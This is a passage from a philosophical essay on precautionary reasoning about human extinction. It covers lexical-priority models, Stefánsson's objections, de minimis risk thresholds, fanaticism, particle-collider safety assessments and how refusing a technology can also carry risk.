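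Ordinary costs and benefits would hardly ever matter, because they count only when the options carry exactly the same probability of extinction, and such ties would be extremely rare. Suppose a government must choose between two railway designs. One would prevent 1,000 road deaths a year, and the other would lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Under the model, the government must choose the second. Stefánsson observes that when extinction is the catastrophe, the model implies Bostrom's maxipok, though as a strict requirement rather than a rule of thumb.

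### Dividing resources among several catastrophes

Critics of precaution say that people who put averting catastrophe first can't explain how to divide resources among several dangers, or between those dangers and everything else. In *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, Steel and Bartha (2023) extend the lexical model to answer this criticism and prove which division is best under various assumptions.

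According to Stefánsson, the extended model distinguishes catastrophes that can happen more than once from *terminal* ones, after which nothing makes any difference. If several equally bad catastrophes could occur together, people should minimise the expected number of them. If the catastrophes are terminal, people should minimise the probability that any occurs.

These two aims can conflict. Suppose one policy leaves a 10% chance of losing two cities together, and another leaves a 15% chance of losing exactly one. The expected loss is 0.2 cities under the first policy and 0.15 under the second, so the second is better. Now suppose that each disaster would kill everyone on Earth. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the first policy is better, with a 10% chance of extinction instead of 15%.

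Minimising the probability of extinction can mean dividing resources between dangers rather than spending everything on the largest. Suppose five research teams face two independent threats, one with a 2% chance of causing extinction and the other with 1%, and each team halves the remaining risk from the threat it works on. If all five work on the larger threat, the total risk is about 1.06%. If three work on the larger and two on the smaller, each threat falls to 0.25% and the total is about 0.5%, the lowest possible. Minimising total risk also involves comparing whole budgets, which avoids the mistake that Martin and Pindyck found in judging each danger alone.

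The division between extinction and everything else is harder to defend. If a sixth team would again halve one of the risks, the model assigns it to that task, and likewise the seventh and the hundredth. Schools get money only if they lower the risk of extinction at least as well as another team would, or if further teams would achieve nothing. The first possibility is plausible, since a society needs educated and reasonably contented people to protect itself. But then the schools would be funded only to prevent extinction, and under this priority it would be wrong to spend anything more on them for the children's sake.

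Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) generalise the model to include *ethical* catastrophes. Their example is the exclusion of men who have sex with men from giving blood, which its supporters justify as a precaution against HIV but which may itself be unjust discrimination. This extension helps Jonas's position, because he wanted to protect humanity's essence as well as its existence. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, an authoritarian world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction. If permanent tyranny counts as a catastrophe on a par with extinction, the first result is −1 for the world government and −0.01 for keeping separate states, so people should refuse the world government.

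### Stefánsson's objection from graded harms

Stefánsson argues that anyone who models precaution with lexical utilities must accept one of three faults: extreme sensitivity to trivial differences, circular preferences, or situations in which no action is permitted.

He begins with harms that come in degrees. Suppose a government treats 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its health advisers agree that without a lockdown there will be at most 9,999, so the government decides that the economic gain justifies staying open. A less trustworthy adviser then predicts 10,000. Because this adviser might be right, no economic gain can now justify staying open. That would make sense only if one more patient mattered enormously, but even if the hospitals have exactly 9,999 beds, the difference is that one person goes without care.

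The government could say that the line between a bad outcome and a catastrophe is vague, so one more patient never turns a bad outcome into a catastrophe. Stefánsson then imagines a series of policies, each of which produces one more patient than the one before and enough extra income to justify it. The government prefers the second policy to the first, the third to the second, and so on. But the final policy produces a plainly catastrophic number of patients, which no income can justify. The government therefore prefers the first policy to the final one, and its preferences form a cycle.

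It might try to break the circle by saying that somewhere in the middle there is no fact about which of two neighbouring policies is better. If it may then choose either, the circle remains possible. If it may choose neither, it has no permitted choice when those are the only two options.

Stefánsson grants that this objection may not apply to extinction, because humanity either survives or it doesn't, so almost dying out may differ in kind from dying out. A referee questioned even this, on the grounds that extinction only limits how many people ever live, which is a matter of degree. If a plague left a few hundred survivors whose descendants died out after 500 years, it would be hard to say whether the plague had caused extinction.

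The concession is reasonable for extinction in the strict sense, but it doesn't cover everything Jonas wanted to protect. Humanity can lose its essence by degrees, as when doctors prescribe slightly more of a drug that makes people docile, and its prospects can be destroyed partly or completely. Stefánsson's first argument still applies to a lexical duty to prevent either loss.

### The version that applies to extinction

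Stefánsson's second argument accepts that extinction is a true either-or harm, and concerns its probability. In 2008, before the first run of the Large Hadron Collider, critics warned that it might create a black hole that would end humanity. Otto Rössler, a German professor of biochemistry, was among the most vocal, and opponents took the matter as far as the European Court of Human Rights. The courts dismissed the claims, and a safety review by CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, found no danger. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead. But he also thinks that nobody could be absolutely certain Rössler was wrong, and that Rössler's arguments should have raised the probability of disaster slightly. Under the lexical model, even that slight increase would have required CERN to abandon the collider, whatever physicists might have learned from it.

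CERN could adopt a probability limit below which it ignores a risk altogether. Suppose Rössler's arguments leave the probability of catastrophe just under the limit, and a second professor's agreement then moves it just over. That small change would turn a permissible project into one that no benefit could justify.

A vague limit leads to the same circle as ignoring small differences in risk between technologies. In Stefánsson's example, God keeps offering a government a little more national income for a very slightly higher chance of extinction, until the chance is clearly too large to ignore. The government can avoid the circle only if, at some point, it may accept neither of two neighbouring offers.

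Pointing out that abandoning the collider also leaves some chance of extinction does not help either, because the lexical model still requires people to choose whichever option has the lower chance, even if the difference is minute.

Stefánsson expects the model's defenders to accept that tiny probabilities can outweigh everything else, and he admits that this second argument is less surprising than the first. The argument also assumes that extinction is only finitely bad, which Jonas would reject. Stefánsson needs this assumption to call a one-in-a-trillion increase in the chance of extinction trivial, and he cites John Broome's remark that we are a finite species on a finite planet. Someone who thinks that no benefit can justify staking humanity's existence doesn't regard the increase as trivial, so accusing the model of extreme sensitivity mostly repeats the disagreement with them.

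The objections of circularity and paralysis are more serious, but they apply only to people who soften the duty with a vague limit. A strict follower of Jonas avoids both, but has no good reason to let CERN switch on its collider unless doing so lowers the risk of extinction.

### Lee-Stronach: a limit that depends on the situation

Lee-Stronach tries to keep lexical priorities without letting every remote possibility determine what we should do. He imagines an official who may raise the speed limit for self-driving cars and who thinks no amount of passengers' pleasure can justify a pedestrian's death. If she raises the limit, there is a 0.1% chance that pedestrians will be careless, with a loss of safety that he puts at 1,000. If she keeps it, people will be complacent, and there is a 45% chance of carelessness with a loss of 2. The expected loss is 1 if she raises the limit and 0.9 if she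 keeps it, so she must keep it, even though raising it would almost certainly do no harm.

His solution lets her ignore any possibility that is sufficiently less probable than the most probable one. With a cut-off of 1 to 99, she ignores the 0.1% chance, so raising the limit has no expected loss and she may do it.

Critics object that any such cut-off is arbitrary. Lee-Stronach replies that the right cut-off is whichever would produce the best expected results if people followed it as a rule, with results ranked by safety first and by pleasure only to break ties. This cut-off varies with the stakes, the quality of the evidence, the time available and how well people handle small probabilities. For example, an official who investigated every conspiracy theory would probably protect the public less well than one who ignored them.

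This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but the reason for ignoring small risks is that people have limited time and ability. Lee-Stronach accepts that more capable decision-makers could take tiny probabilities into account, which would bring back the original problem. A government deciding about a single dangerous machine can spend years calculating, so it has much less excuse for ignoring small risks than the traffic official. And if preventing extinction comes first, people may ignore a small risk of extinction only when doing so makes extinction less likely overall, perhaps by freeing experts to work on larger dangers. Ignoring small risks can also go wrong, as it does in the example, where the official chooses the option with the greater expected loss of safety because the possibility she ignored was the worst one.

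Lee-Stronach addresses the problem of acts that are permissible singly but not together by requiring people to settle how they describe a decision before applying the cut-off. If they care about who bears a risk, they should list the dangers to different groups separately. They may instead care only about whether the disaster happens, however it comes about. He thinks this can be appropriate for a danger that affects everyone equally, such as a nuclear catastrophe. Extinction is the clearest case, so the society should treat the 1,000 projects as one programme with a 0.09% chance of killing everyone, which is too large to ignore if the cut-off is one in a million.

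The answer works if all the projects come up for approval together, but if they arrive one at a time, each project's risk still looks small enough to ignore. Stefánsson adds that with a precise cut-off of this kind, a slight change in the odds can still turn a permissible project into a forbidden one.

### Lee-Stronach's alternative: limited benefits

In a later chapter, Lee-Stronach offers a different model that has no cut-off and keeps continuity. Suppose saving a life is worth 10, and each additional headache cured adds less value than the last, so that the total never reaches 10 even for an infinite number. Saving a life for certain is then better than curing any number of headaches. But a charity with only a 1% chance of saving a life has an expected value of 0.1, so curing thousands of headaches, worth about 5, is better.

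A defender of humanity's existence could similarly hold that ordinary benefits, however large, never add up to the value of survival. No benefit would then justify certain extinction, but a large one could justify a small chance of it. Charles Jones's model has this structure when η is above 1. This view avoids all three results in Huemer's trilemma, but only by permitting the gambles that Jonas prohibits.

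It also has its own difficulty, which Lee-Stronach raises. Suppose a donor who has just paid to cure thousands of headaches receives another $1,000, which she can spend on curing more headaches or on trying to save a life. If the headaches already cured count, curing more is worth almost nothing, and she should try to save the life. If they don't count, she should cure headaches again, but she can then make the same $1,000 do more good by paying in instalments, because each donation starts from zero.

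The same question arises for technology. If all of humanity's past progress counts towards the limit, the next great invention may be worth almost nothing and so justify hardly any risk. If past progress doesn't count, engineers can justify a larger total risk by dividing one invention into ten.

### Martin Smith: ignoring what would be abnormal

Smith agrees with Lee-Stronach that people should sometimes ignore small risks, but he thinks probability is the wrong way to decide which ones. He imagines a pile of ten million identical pills. One is poisoned and the rest cure headaches. If people may ignore any outcome less likely than one in five million, they may hand a friend a pill from the pile. If ten pills are poisoned instead, the chance of poisoning is one in a million, which is too large to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each outcome has a chance of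 one in ten million, and people may ignore them all.

If every pill counts as a separate outcome, including the harmless ones, every outcome is improbable enough to ignore and nothing is left to base a decision on. Lee-Stronach's odds-based cut-off prevents this because it always keeps the most probable outcome. But the recommendation can still change when somebody describes the outcomes in finer detail. A company could make its programme of 1,000 projects look safe by listing extinction by each project as a separate outcome.

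Smith proposes that people should ignore an outcome only if it would be *abnormal*, meaning that it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a working car dies on a short trip to the pharmacy, something must have gone wrong, such as the brakes failing or the driver fainting. People may therefore ignore that risk when deciding whether to fetch painkillers. But if someone takes a pill at random from a pile that contains a poisoned one, picking the poisoned pill needs no more explanation than picking any other, so people may not ignore that risk even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned. For outcomes that are normal enough to count, Smith uses ordinary probabilities and the lexical ranking.

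This gives defenders of absolute duties an answer to the argument from everyday risks. Many people would refuse a gamble that pays $10 but carries a tiny chance of death, yet they would cross a road to pick up a $10 note. Defenders of expected value call this inconsistent when the probabilities are equal. Smith replies that a person can reasonably treat the two risks differently, because a fatal accident on a quiet road would need a special explanation and losing the gamble would not.

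Abnormality also combines differently from probability. The probabilities of separate disasters add up, but "either this disaster or that one" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. If extinction by each of the 1,000 projects is abnormal enough to ignore, then so is extinction by at least one of them, and the society may carry out all 1,000. Acts that are permissible individually therefore remain permissible together, which Huemer thought a limit on risk could not guarantee.

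This problem is very serious when the outcome is extinction. With a million such projects instead of 1,000, the chance that at least one kills everyone is about 59%. By Smith's rules, that outcome is still at least as abnormal as the least abnormal case of a single project killing everyone, so people may ignore it. Smith recognises that his theory can let people ignore a highly probable outcome, and he calls this troubling. He suggests a more demanding standard of abnormality when the stakes are high, and points out that his theory permits people to ignore such outcomes but doesn't require them to. Neither reply is enough here, because a duty to protect humanity should not leave people free to ignore a 59% chance of extinction.

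The theory can also permit the more probable of two dangers. Suppose a laboratory has a billion virus samples, one of which would kill everyone, and plans to release one at random. Smith's account forbids this, because if the deadly sample were the one released, that would need no special explanation. The atmospheric ignition that Teller feared would have needed one, since several good physicists would have had to overlook the same mistake. Under Smith's account, people could therefore ignore the danger of ignition even if they thought the chance of such a mistake was far greater than one in a billion.

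Stefánsson thinks Smith's limit also produces sudden jumps, because a slight difference in abnormality can decide whether a danger counts. This is less clear than it is for probabilities, because Smith measures abnormality in whole steps, and a full step may be a substantial difference. A more practical problem is that people judge abnormality from experience of how things usually go, and they have plenty of experience with car journeys but not with the first machine of its kind.

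### The pragmatic defence

In a passage that Stefánsson quotes, Bartha and DesRoches defend the model as a practical tool for two situations, so they don't need to show that avoiding catastrophe truly has infinite priority. In the first situation, the stakes are high but the probabilities and values are too imprecise for an expected-value calculation. In the second, a person would accept some risk of catastrophe in principle, but none within the "realistic range of utilities and probabilities". Steel and Bartha similarly say the model may be a good enough approximation and may lead to better results than one that demands precise probabilities.

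Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that the true ranking of outcomes has a lexical structure, but he accepts that the lexical model may still be defensible as a practical guide. His examples depend on unrealistically exact predictions and on offers that no government will ever receive. Someone with little time and poor information could do better with the lexical model than with a cost-benefit analysis full of invented numbers.

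In the first situation, the model helps when people can tell which option is safer. If *p* is between 0.1% and 20% and the present course is certainly safe, they can choose the present course without estimating *p* more precisely. But if the present course has its own risk of extinction, somewhere between 0.05% and 5%, the ranges overlap and people can't tell which option is safer. They then need a further rule, such as comparing the highest probability in each range.

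The second situation arises only for some technologies. On Bostrom's estimates of future lives, expected value is nearly as strict as the lexical model about one-time benefits, so people may as well use the simpler lexical model for those. But when a technology would improve the whole future, as in the worked case, the two give opposite advice about a 1% risk, so the lexical model is a poor approximation for the technologies whose supporters promise the most.

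A person who uses the model for these reasons should stop using it when better estimates become available. Used this way, the model is much closer to Jonas's "pragmatic rule" about which forecasts to believe than to his axiom. In the worked case, everyone already knows *p*, so the pragmatic defence gives no reason to refuse a 1% risk.

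## Whether very small probabilities of extinction should count

Under the lexical model, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction outweighs every ordinary benefit. Expected-value reasoning has a similar problem, because a large enough loss can offset any probability, however small. On Nick Bostrom's larger estimate of 10⁵² future lives, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ saves an expected trillion people, so someone who maximised expected value would let a billion people die to achieve it.

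### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that people who are unsure whether God exists should try to believe. If God exists, believers gain eternal happiness, and if not, they lose little. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so Pascal did not need to estimate how likely it is that God exists.

Ignoring the odds also undermines Pascal's wager. According to the *many-gods objection*, some other god might exist who sends Pascal's believers to hell for ever, and that possibility has infinite weight too. Rendall adds the philosopher Alan Hájek's point that someone who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger might still come to believe in God one day. That small chance gives going out for a hamburger an infinite expected value as well.

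Treating a loss as infinite causes the same trouble here as it did for the doctor choosing between three medicines. Burning coal might set off runaway warming, but cutting emissions might conceivably cause a depression that ends in nuclear war. If extinction is infinitely bad, the two risks count equally even though the first disaster is far more likely. In the worked case, an infinite loss gave a clear answer only because the present course carried no risk.

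Probabilities therefore matter only if the loss is finite. But a finite loss can still be enormous, which leads to *fanaticism*, the implication that a tiny probability of an enormous value outweighs any certain modest good. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day sustain vast numbers of happy minds. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, provided that enough lives are at stake.

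Small risks of extinction usually raise the reverse of this case, which Jeffrey Sanford Russell calls *negative fanaticism*. It means accepting a certain loss, however large, to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one. But fanaticism can also favor accepting near-certain extinction for a small chance of a magnificent future, as in MacAskill and Assadi's gamble.

### A chain of small trades

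Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) shows why fanaticism is hard to avoid. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with a probability of 99.9%. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each seems worth making. After 1,000 trades the ticket has a 37% chance of working. After 50,000 it has less than one chance in 10²¹, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

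There are three ways out, and each gives up something that most people believe.

| Response to the devil | Principle given up | A view with this result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one of the trades (*timidity*) | A large enough gain can make up for a slightly lower probability | Value has an upper limit |
| Accept them all (*recklessness*) | A certain good is better than almost no chance of anything | Expected value with no upper limit |
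| Prefer each new ticket to the one before, but not the last to the first | Transitivity | Small differences in risk don't count |

Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity commits people to much more than ordinary prudence, though it can look like prudence because a person who already has a ticket for a million years has a lot to lose. Suppose a rescue machine has a 10% chance of starting and saves 1,000 people if it does. An engineer can modify it so that, when it starts, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people otherwise. This is plainly an improvement. A second modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such modifications, the machine saves an astronomical number of people 99% of the time it starts, and nobody otherwise. A timid person may have to say that the original machine was at least as good, because the chance of saving anyone has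 fallen from 10% to 9.9%.

An upper limit on value doesn't even stop very small probabilities from determining which option is best. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was equally happy, although a conspiracy theory holds that somebody faked the records. If the historians are right, the world's total value is already close to the limit, so a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true can therefore be better than one that helps everyone alive only if the historians are right.

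Recklessness has problems of its own. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. The expected value is infinite, so a reckless person prefers the gamble to any of its possible results and would swap any winnings for another turn. Reckless people also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. A civilisation that reasoned this way could devote nearly all its resources to searching for infinite value, and would stop only when it became completely certain that none existed.

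Deciding that timidity is probably correct may not settle whether very small probabilities of extinction should count. Some philosophers treat doubt about values like doubt about facts, and average across the theories they find credible, weighting each by their credence in it. If one of those theories puts no limit on value, the average has no limit either, however little credence the theory gets. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this could equally be a reason to reject the averaging.

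### Wilkinson's defence and the replies

Wilkinson accepts recklessness. He distrusts the intuition against it because people reason badly about small probabilities. In studies he cites, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than a safe one, and subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

His most original argument relies on uncertainty about events that nobody can now change. Suppose someone would rather save one person for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number. This person is also very unsure how much good and bad the world has already contained, for example in the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. If that uncertainty is spread widely enough, saving one person hardly affects the chance that the world's total value reaches any given level. If the number it could save is large enough,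 the gamble then gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level as saving one person does, and a better chance of reaching some, so even a very weak principle of rational choice favours it.

But if archaeologists established exactly what had happened in the Indus Valley, this person would save the one life, whatever the findings were. The person must therefore gamble now while knowing that they would reject the gamble if they had all the facts. The person can avoid this only by letting what happened thousands of years ago affect the choice, which Wilkinson also finds absurd.

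The argument is ingenious, but it requires enormous uncertainty about the past. With the kind of distribution Wilkinson uses, the spread must be roughly the certain benefit divided by the probability of the prize. If the certain benefit is one life, that is about a billion lives for a one-in-a-billion chance, and about 10¹⁰⁰ lives for a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Hardly anyone is that unsure about the past, so the argument is weakest at the odds where fanaticism is hardest to believe.

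The philosopher Bradley Monton objects to fanaticism because people live only once. A policy of taking very long shots does well on average over many tries, but nobody lives long enough to make that many. Wilkinson replies that the moral value of the world depends on the decisions of countless people, so some of the long shots will eventually succeed. This is a fair reply about donations, but it doesn't work for gambles with extinction, because after the first loss nobody would be left to make the other decisions, unless we count decision-makers on other planets.

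Christian Tarsney takes a middle position in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2025). He argues that nobody can reject all fanatical choices without giving up one of three very plausible principles, namely that preferences shouldn't run in a circle, that any outcome could be better or worse, and that a minimal version of dominance holds. But he thinks an argument *for* fanaticism needs much more contentious premises. According to an online summary of the paper, he suggests that sceptics adopt *permissivism*, under which people's preferences are incomplete and are neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism. This gives up completeness, which was already easier to doubt than the other standard axioms. It would also give governments little guidance, because they could either heed or disregard a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction.

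### Ignoring very small risks

A more popular proposal is to set a probability threshold and let people ignore any risk below it, called a *de minimis risk*. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested something similar in 1714. In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Martin Smith illustrates the proposal's appeal with a shopper choosing between two supermarkets. The road to one passes some diplomatic buildings, so driving there carries a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking peace talks and starting a nuclear war. Multiplied by the number of deaths, that chance could outweigh the differences in distance and price. Smith thinks the shopper may ignore the risk, and not merely to save the trouble of calculating.

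However, people can get below a limit by dividing a risk into smaller ones, as Smith's own example of the pills showed. To fix this, Beckstead and Thomas offer *tail discounting*, in which people rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extremes at each end, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. If extinction is the worst outcome, describing it in a thousand different ways no longer causes people to ignore it. But a regulator who judges 1,000 projects one at a time can still approve them all.

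A sharp limit can make a tiny change in risk decisive, as it did in the case of CERN's collider, and a larger change almost worthless. If the limit is one in a million, reducing the risk that a project causes extinction from 0.99 in a million to zero counts only as a tie-breaker.

Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson reject the idea of de minimis risks altogether. Smith answers three of their objections to his version of the idea, in which a risk is negligible if the event would be abnormal rather than merely improbable.

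- *Pointless danger.* Suppose two actions turn out equally well unless some negligible possibility occurs, in which case the second is much worse. People who ignore that possibility may choose the second, though it is never better. Smith suggests using ordinary expected value to break such ties.
- *Cheap precautions.* People could ignore conditions that doctors can treat easily, such as diabetes or early Lyme disease. Smith replies that symptoms or a tick bite would make the illness less abnormal, so that people might have to consider it. Without any such evidence, he thinks they may ignore it.
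- *Severe harms.* Building materials rarely give off dangerous amounts of radon, a radioactive gas, but builders shouldn't ignore the possibility. Smith agrees about radon, since a low average doesn't make a high reading hard to explain. He denies that every extreme harm must count, and the shopper is his counterexample.

The tie-breaker is only a partial solution, because it applies only if the safer action costs nothing extra. If a laboratory could remove a negligible risk of extinction for $100, the two actions would no longer tie, and Smith's theory would permit the laboratory to keep the money. It would also permit the laboratory to spend it, because people may always choose by ordinary expected value instead. But Lundgren and Stefánsson object to the permission to ignore the danger.

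Petra Kosonen argues in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* that people who ignore small probabilities violate independence and continuity, and that others can exploit them as a result. Suppose a government ignores risks below one in a million, and using a certain machine would carry a 1.5 in a million risk of extinction. A coin toss will decide whether the government may use it. Before the toss, the plan "use it if the coin lands heads" carries a risk of 0.75 in a million, so the government ignores the risk and pays for fuel. If the coin lands heads, the risk is now 1.5 in a million, and the government refuses to switch the machine on. If it lands tails, the government may not use the machine, so the money is wasted either way.

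The government could avoid the waste by keeping to its plan, but it would then have to run a risk that it considers unacceptable when it acts. Defenders can reply that few real decisions have this structure, and that people with limited time need some way to ignore some possibilities, though limited time is a weaker excuse for a government than for a shopper.

Ignoring tiny risks might also change less than its supporters hope. According to a summary, Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* argues that discounting small probabilities would not defeat the case for putting the far future first. Estimates such as one in six for an existential catastrophe this century are far above any reasonable threshold for ignoring a risk. A threshold matters much more for a single experiment, such as a particle collider, where the physicists involved think the danger is tiny.

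### What the collider physicists could show

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, reviewed the disasters it might cause, including the strangelet that worried Richard Posner. They relied mainly on theory, which gave strong reasons to think the machine could not make a dangerous strangelet. They also used the observation that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without converting it into strange matter.

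Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, writing from CERN, used the observed rate of stellar explosions to calculate that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million. If collisions between cosmic rays produced dangerous strangelets, some would end up inside stars and make them explode, and astronomers would see more such explosions than they do.

In 2008, CERN's own safety group estimated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced as many comparable collisions as about 100,000 complete runs of the Large Hadron Collider. The group found no basis for concern and didn't express the risk as a probability. But Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had pointed out in 2005 that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to report its destruction. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might also fly straight through the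 planet, whereas one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay inside it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore examined white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole, and found that their long survival ruled out the danger.

The physicist Adrian Kent thought that some of this work accepted far too much risk. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), he multiplied the published bounds by the world's population, then about six billion. A bound of 2 in 100 million allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious bound from the Brookhaven review allows up to 60,000. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment expected to kill 120 people. Kent argued that to match existing policy on radiation, the risk could be no higher than about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, even if future generations were ignored.

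A bound is the highest risk that the evidence leaves open, and the true risk could be zero. Kent complained that commentators, including at first the Brookhaven reviewers, had offered the bounds as sufficient reassurance by themselves. Without the bounds, the case for safety rests on theory, and somebody has to judge how far to trust that theory.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg took up that question in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they give the probability *on the assumption that their argument is sound*. The full probability is

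P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a published calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in 10 million to the roughly one in a billion that applies if the calculation is sound. The total is about 100 times the published figure, and a more exact calculation would hardly change that total.

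A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is fair to scientists. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg use the rate at which journals retract papers as a rough guide, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

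A second argument can help a great deal. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk in the example falls back to about 1.1 in a billion. This is a good reason to value the evidence from the Moon and the stars alongside the theory. But the second argument adds much less if it shares a hidden assumption with the first.

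The expected-value calculation depends heavily on the 1 in 10,000 figure for the chance of catastrophe if a well-tested theory is wrong in some unknown way, and nobody has evidence for that figure. If it is one in a million, the total risk is about 2 in a billion, or 16 expected deaths among eight billion people. If it is 1 in 100, the total is about 1 in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths. The analyst therefore has to choose based mostly on a guess. The same doubt makes a very low de minimis limit almost impossible to apply, since one calculation can't show that a new machine's risk is below one in a billion.

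A duty like Jonas's seems better protected, because it doesn't depend on a precise probability. But it must separate well-grounded possibilities from fantasies, and an undiscovered mistake in a safety argument is hard to classify. Nobody can describe how the disaster would happen, yet scientists make mistakes at a rate we can roughly measure. If the chance of a mistake is enough to make a danger well-grounded, the prohibition covers almost every new technology. It also covers refusing the technology, because the argument that refusal is safe may be flawed too. If the chance of a mistake is not enough, the prohibition doesn't cover what may be the largest part of the risk.

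Rendall illustrates this difficulty with television broadcasts, which might conceivably attract hostile visitors from space. He is unwilling to dismiss even that possibility out of hand, but he would limit Jonas's duty to a few dangers, such as climate change and nuclear war, where people have good reason to think one course of action riskier than another. This limit keeps the duty usable only by excluding the chance of an undiscovered mistake.

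## When refusing a technology is also dangerous: the case of advanced AI

Refusing a dangerous technology protects humanity only if refusing is safer than developing it. Suppose that in the worked case the present course carries a 5% chance of extinction, perhaps from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and that the technology would remove those dangers but bring a risk *p* of its own. The present course is now worth 95, and developing the technology is still worth 110 × (1 − *p*).

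### The worked case with a dangerous present course

If everyone knows *p*, a person who gives lexical priority to humanity's survival must now develop the technology whenever *p* is below 5%. At exactly 5%, the options tie on survival and the better world breaks the tie. Someone who maximises expected value develops the technology whenever *p* is below about 13.6%. The two still disagree between those figures, but the lexical duty no longer works as a prohibition, because at a *p* of 4.9% it requires the society to develop the technology, even if the new world were worth only 20.

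Applying the duty now also requires an estimate of *p*, which removes its main practical advantage. If *p* may lie anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, the duty does not settle whether to develop the technology, because developing it could be either safer or more dangerous than the present course. The two analysts who spread their belief over that range in different ways arrived at averages of about 10% and 3.8%. Under the lexical duty, the first must refuse the technology and the second must develop it. Under expected value, both should develop it, since both averages are below 13.6%. The duty is therefore more sensitive to numerical probabilities here than expected value is, even though people often favour absolute duties because they distrust such probabilities.

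| Rule | Safe present course | Present course with a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical duty, *p* known | Develop only if *p* is zero | Develop if *p* is at most 5% |
| Expected value, *p* known | Develop if *p* is below 9.1% | Develop if *p* is below 13.6% |
| Lexical duty, *p* from 0.1% to 20% | Present course | No verdict |
| Maximin over outcomes, same range | Present course | Tie, since both can end in extinction |
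| Maxmin expected utility, same range | Present course | Present course (95 against 88) |
| Minimax regret, same range | Present course | Develop (7 against 14.89) |

Maxmin expected utility still favours refusal because developing could be worth as little as 88. Minimax regret now favours developing, because the society could lose 14.89 by refusing a technology that turned out to be safe and only 7 by developing one that turned out to be dangerous.

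This assumes that the technology removes the other dangers. If it leaves them in place, its own risk is added to the 5%, and the lexical duty forbids it as strictly as before.

| Share of the 5% danger that the technology removes | Highest acceptable added risk, lexical duty | Highest acceptable added risk, expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.1% |
| Half | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| All | 5% | 13.6% |

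A follower of Jonas could object that a society wagers nothing by declining a new technology. But this would mean refusing a technology with a 0.1% risk and living with a risk fifty times as great. That is hard to defend if the duty exists because humanity must go on existing.

A better objection is that the choice has more than two options. According to a study of natural catastrophes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, the risk of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. A 5% danger would therefore come almost entirely from human activity, and Jonas could say that people should stop taking the older risks before they take a new one to offset them. The lexical duty would require governments to get rid of nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens directly if they could, but the case is harder if they can't or won't.

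### Growth as a way out of danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress may lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk in the short run. The simplest version of their model includes only *state risk*, which means that the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. For example, the danger from knowing how to build nuclear weapons lasts as long as people have that knowledge.

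Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a yearly extinction risk of 0.5%, after which the risk is negligible. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of surviving it is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. If progress is twice as fast and the stage lasts 50 years, the chance is about 78%. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because people would face the same risk every year forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that going back to the technology of 1924 would not help for long, since humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If no safe stage arrives, extinction is certain at any speed, so acceleration can't make it more likely.

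That argument gives no reason to expect a safe stage. For this they turn to wealth. They let *A* stand for the most that people could consume and *x* for the share they do consume, with the rest given up for safety. The yearly risk is proportional to

*A*^α × *x*^β.

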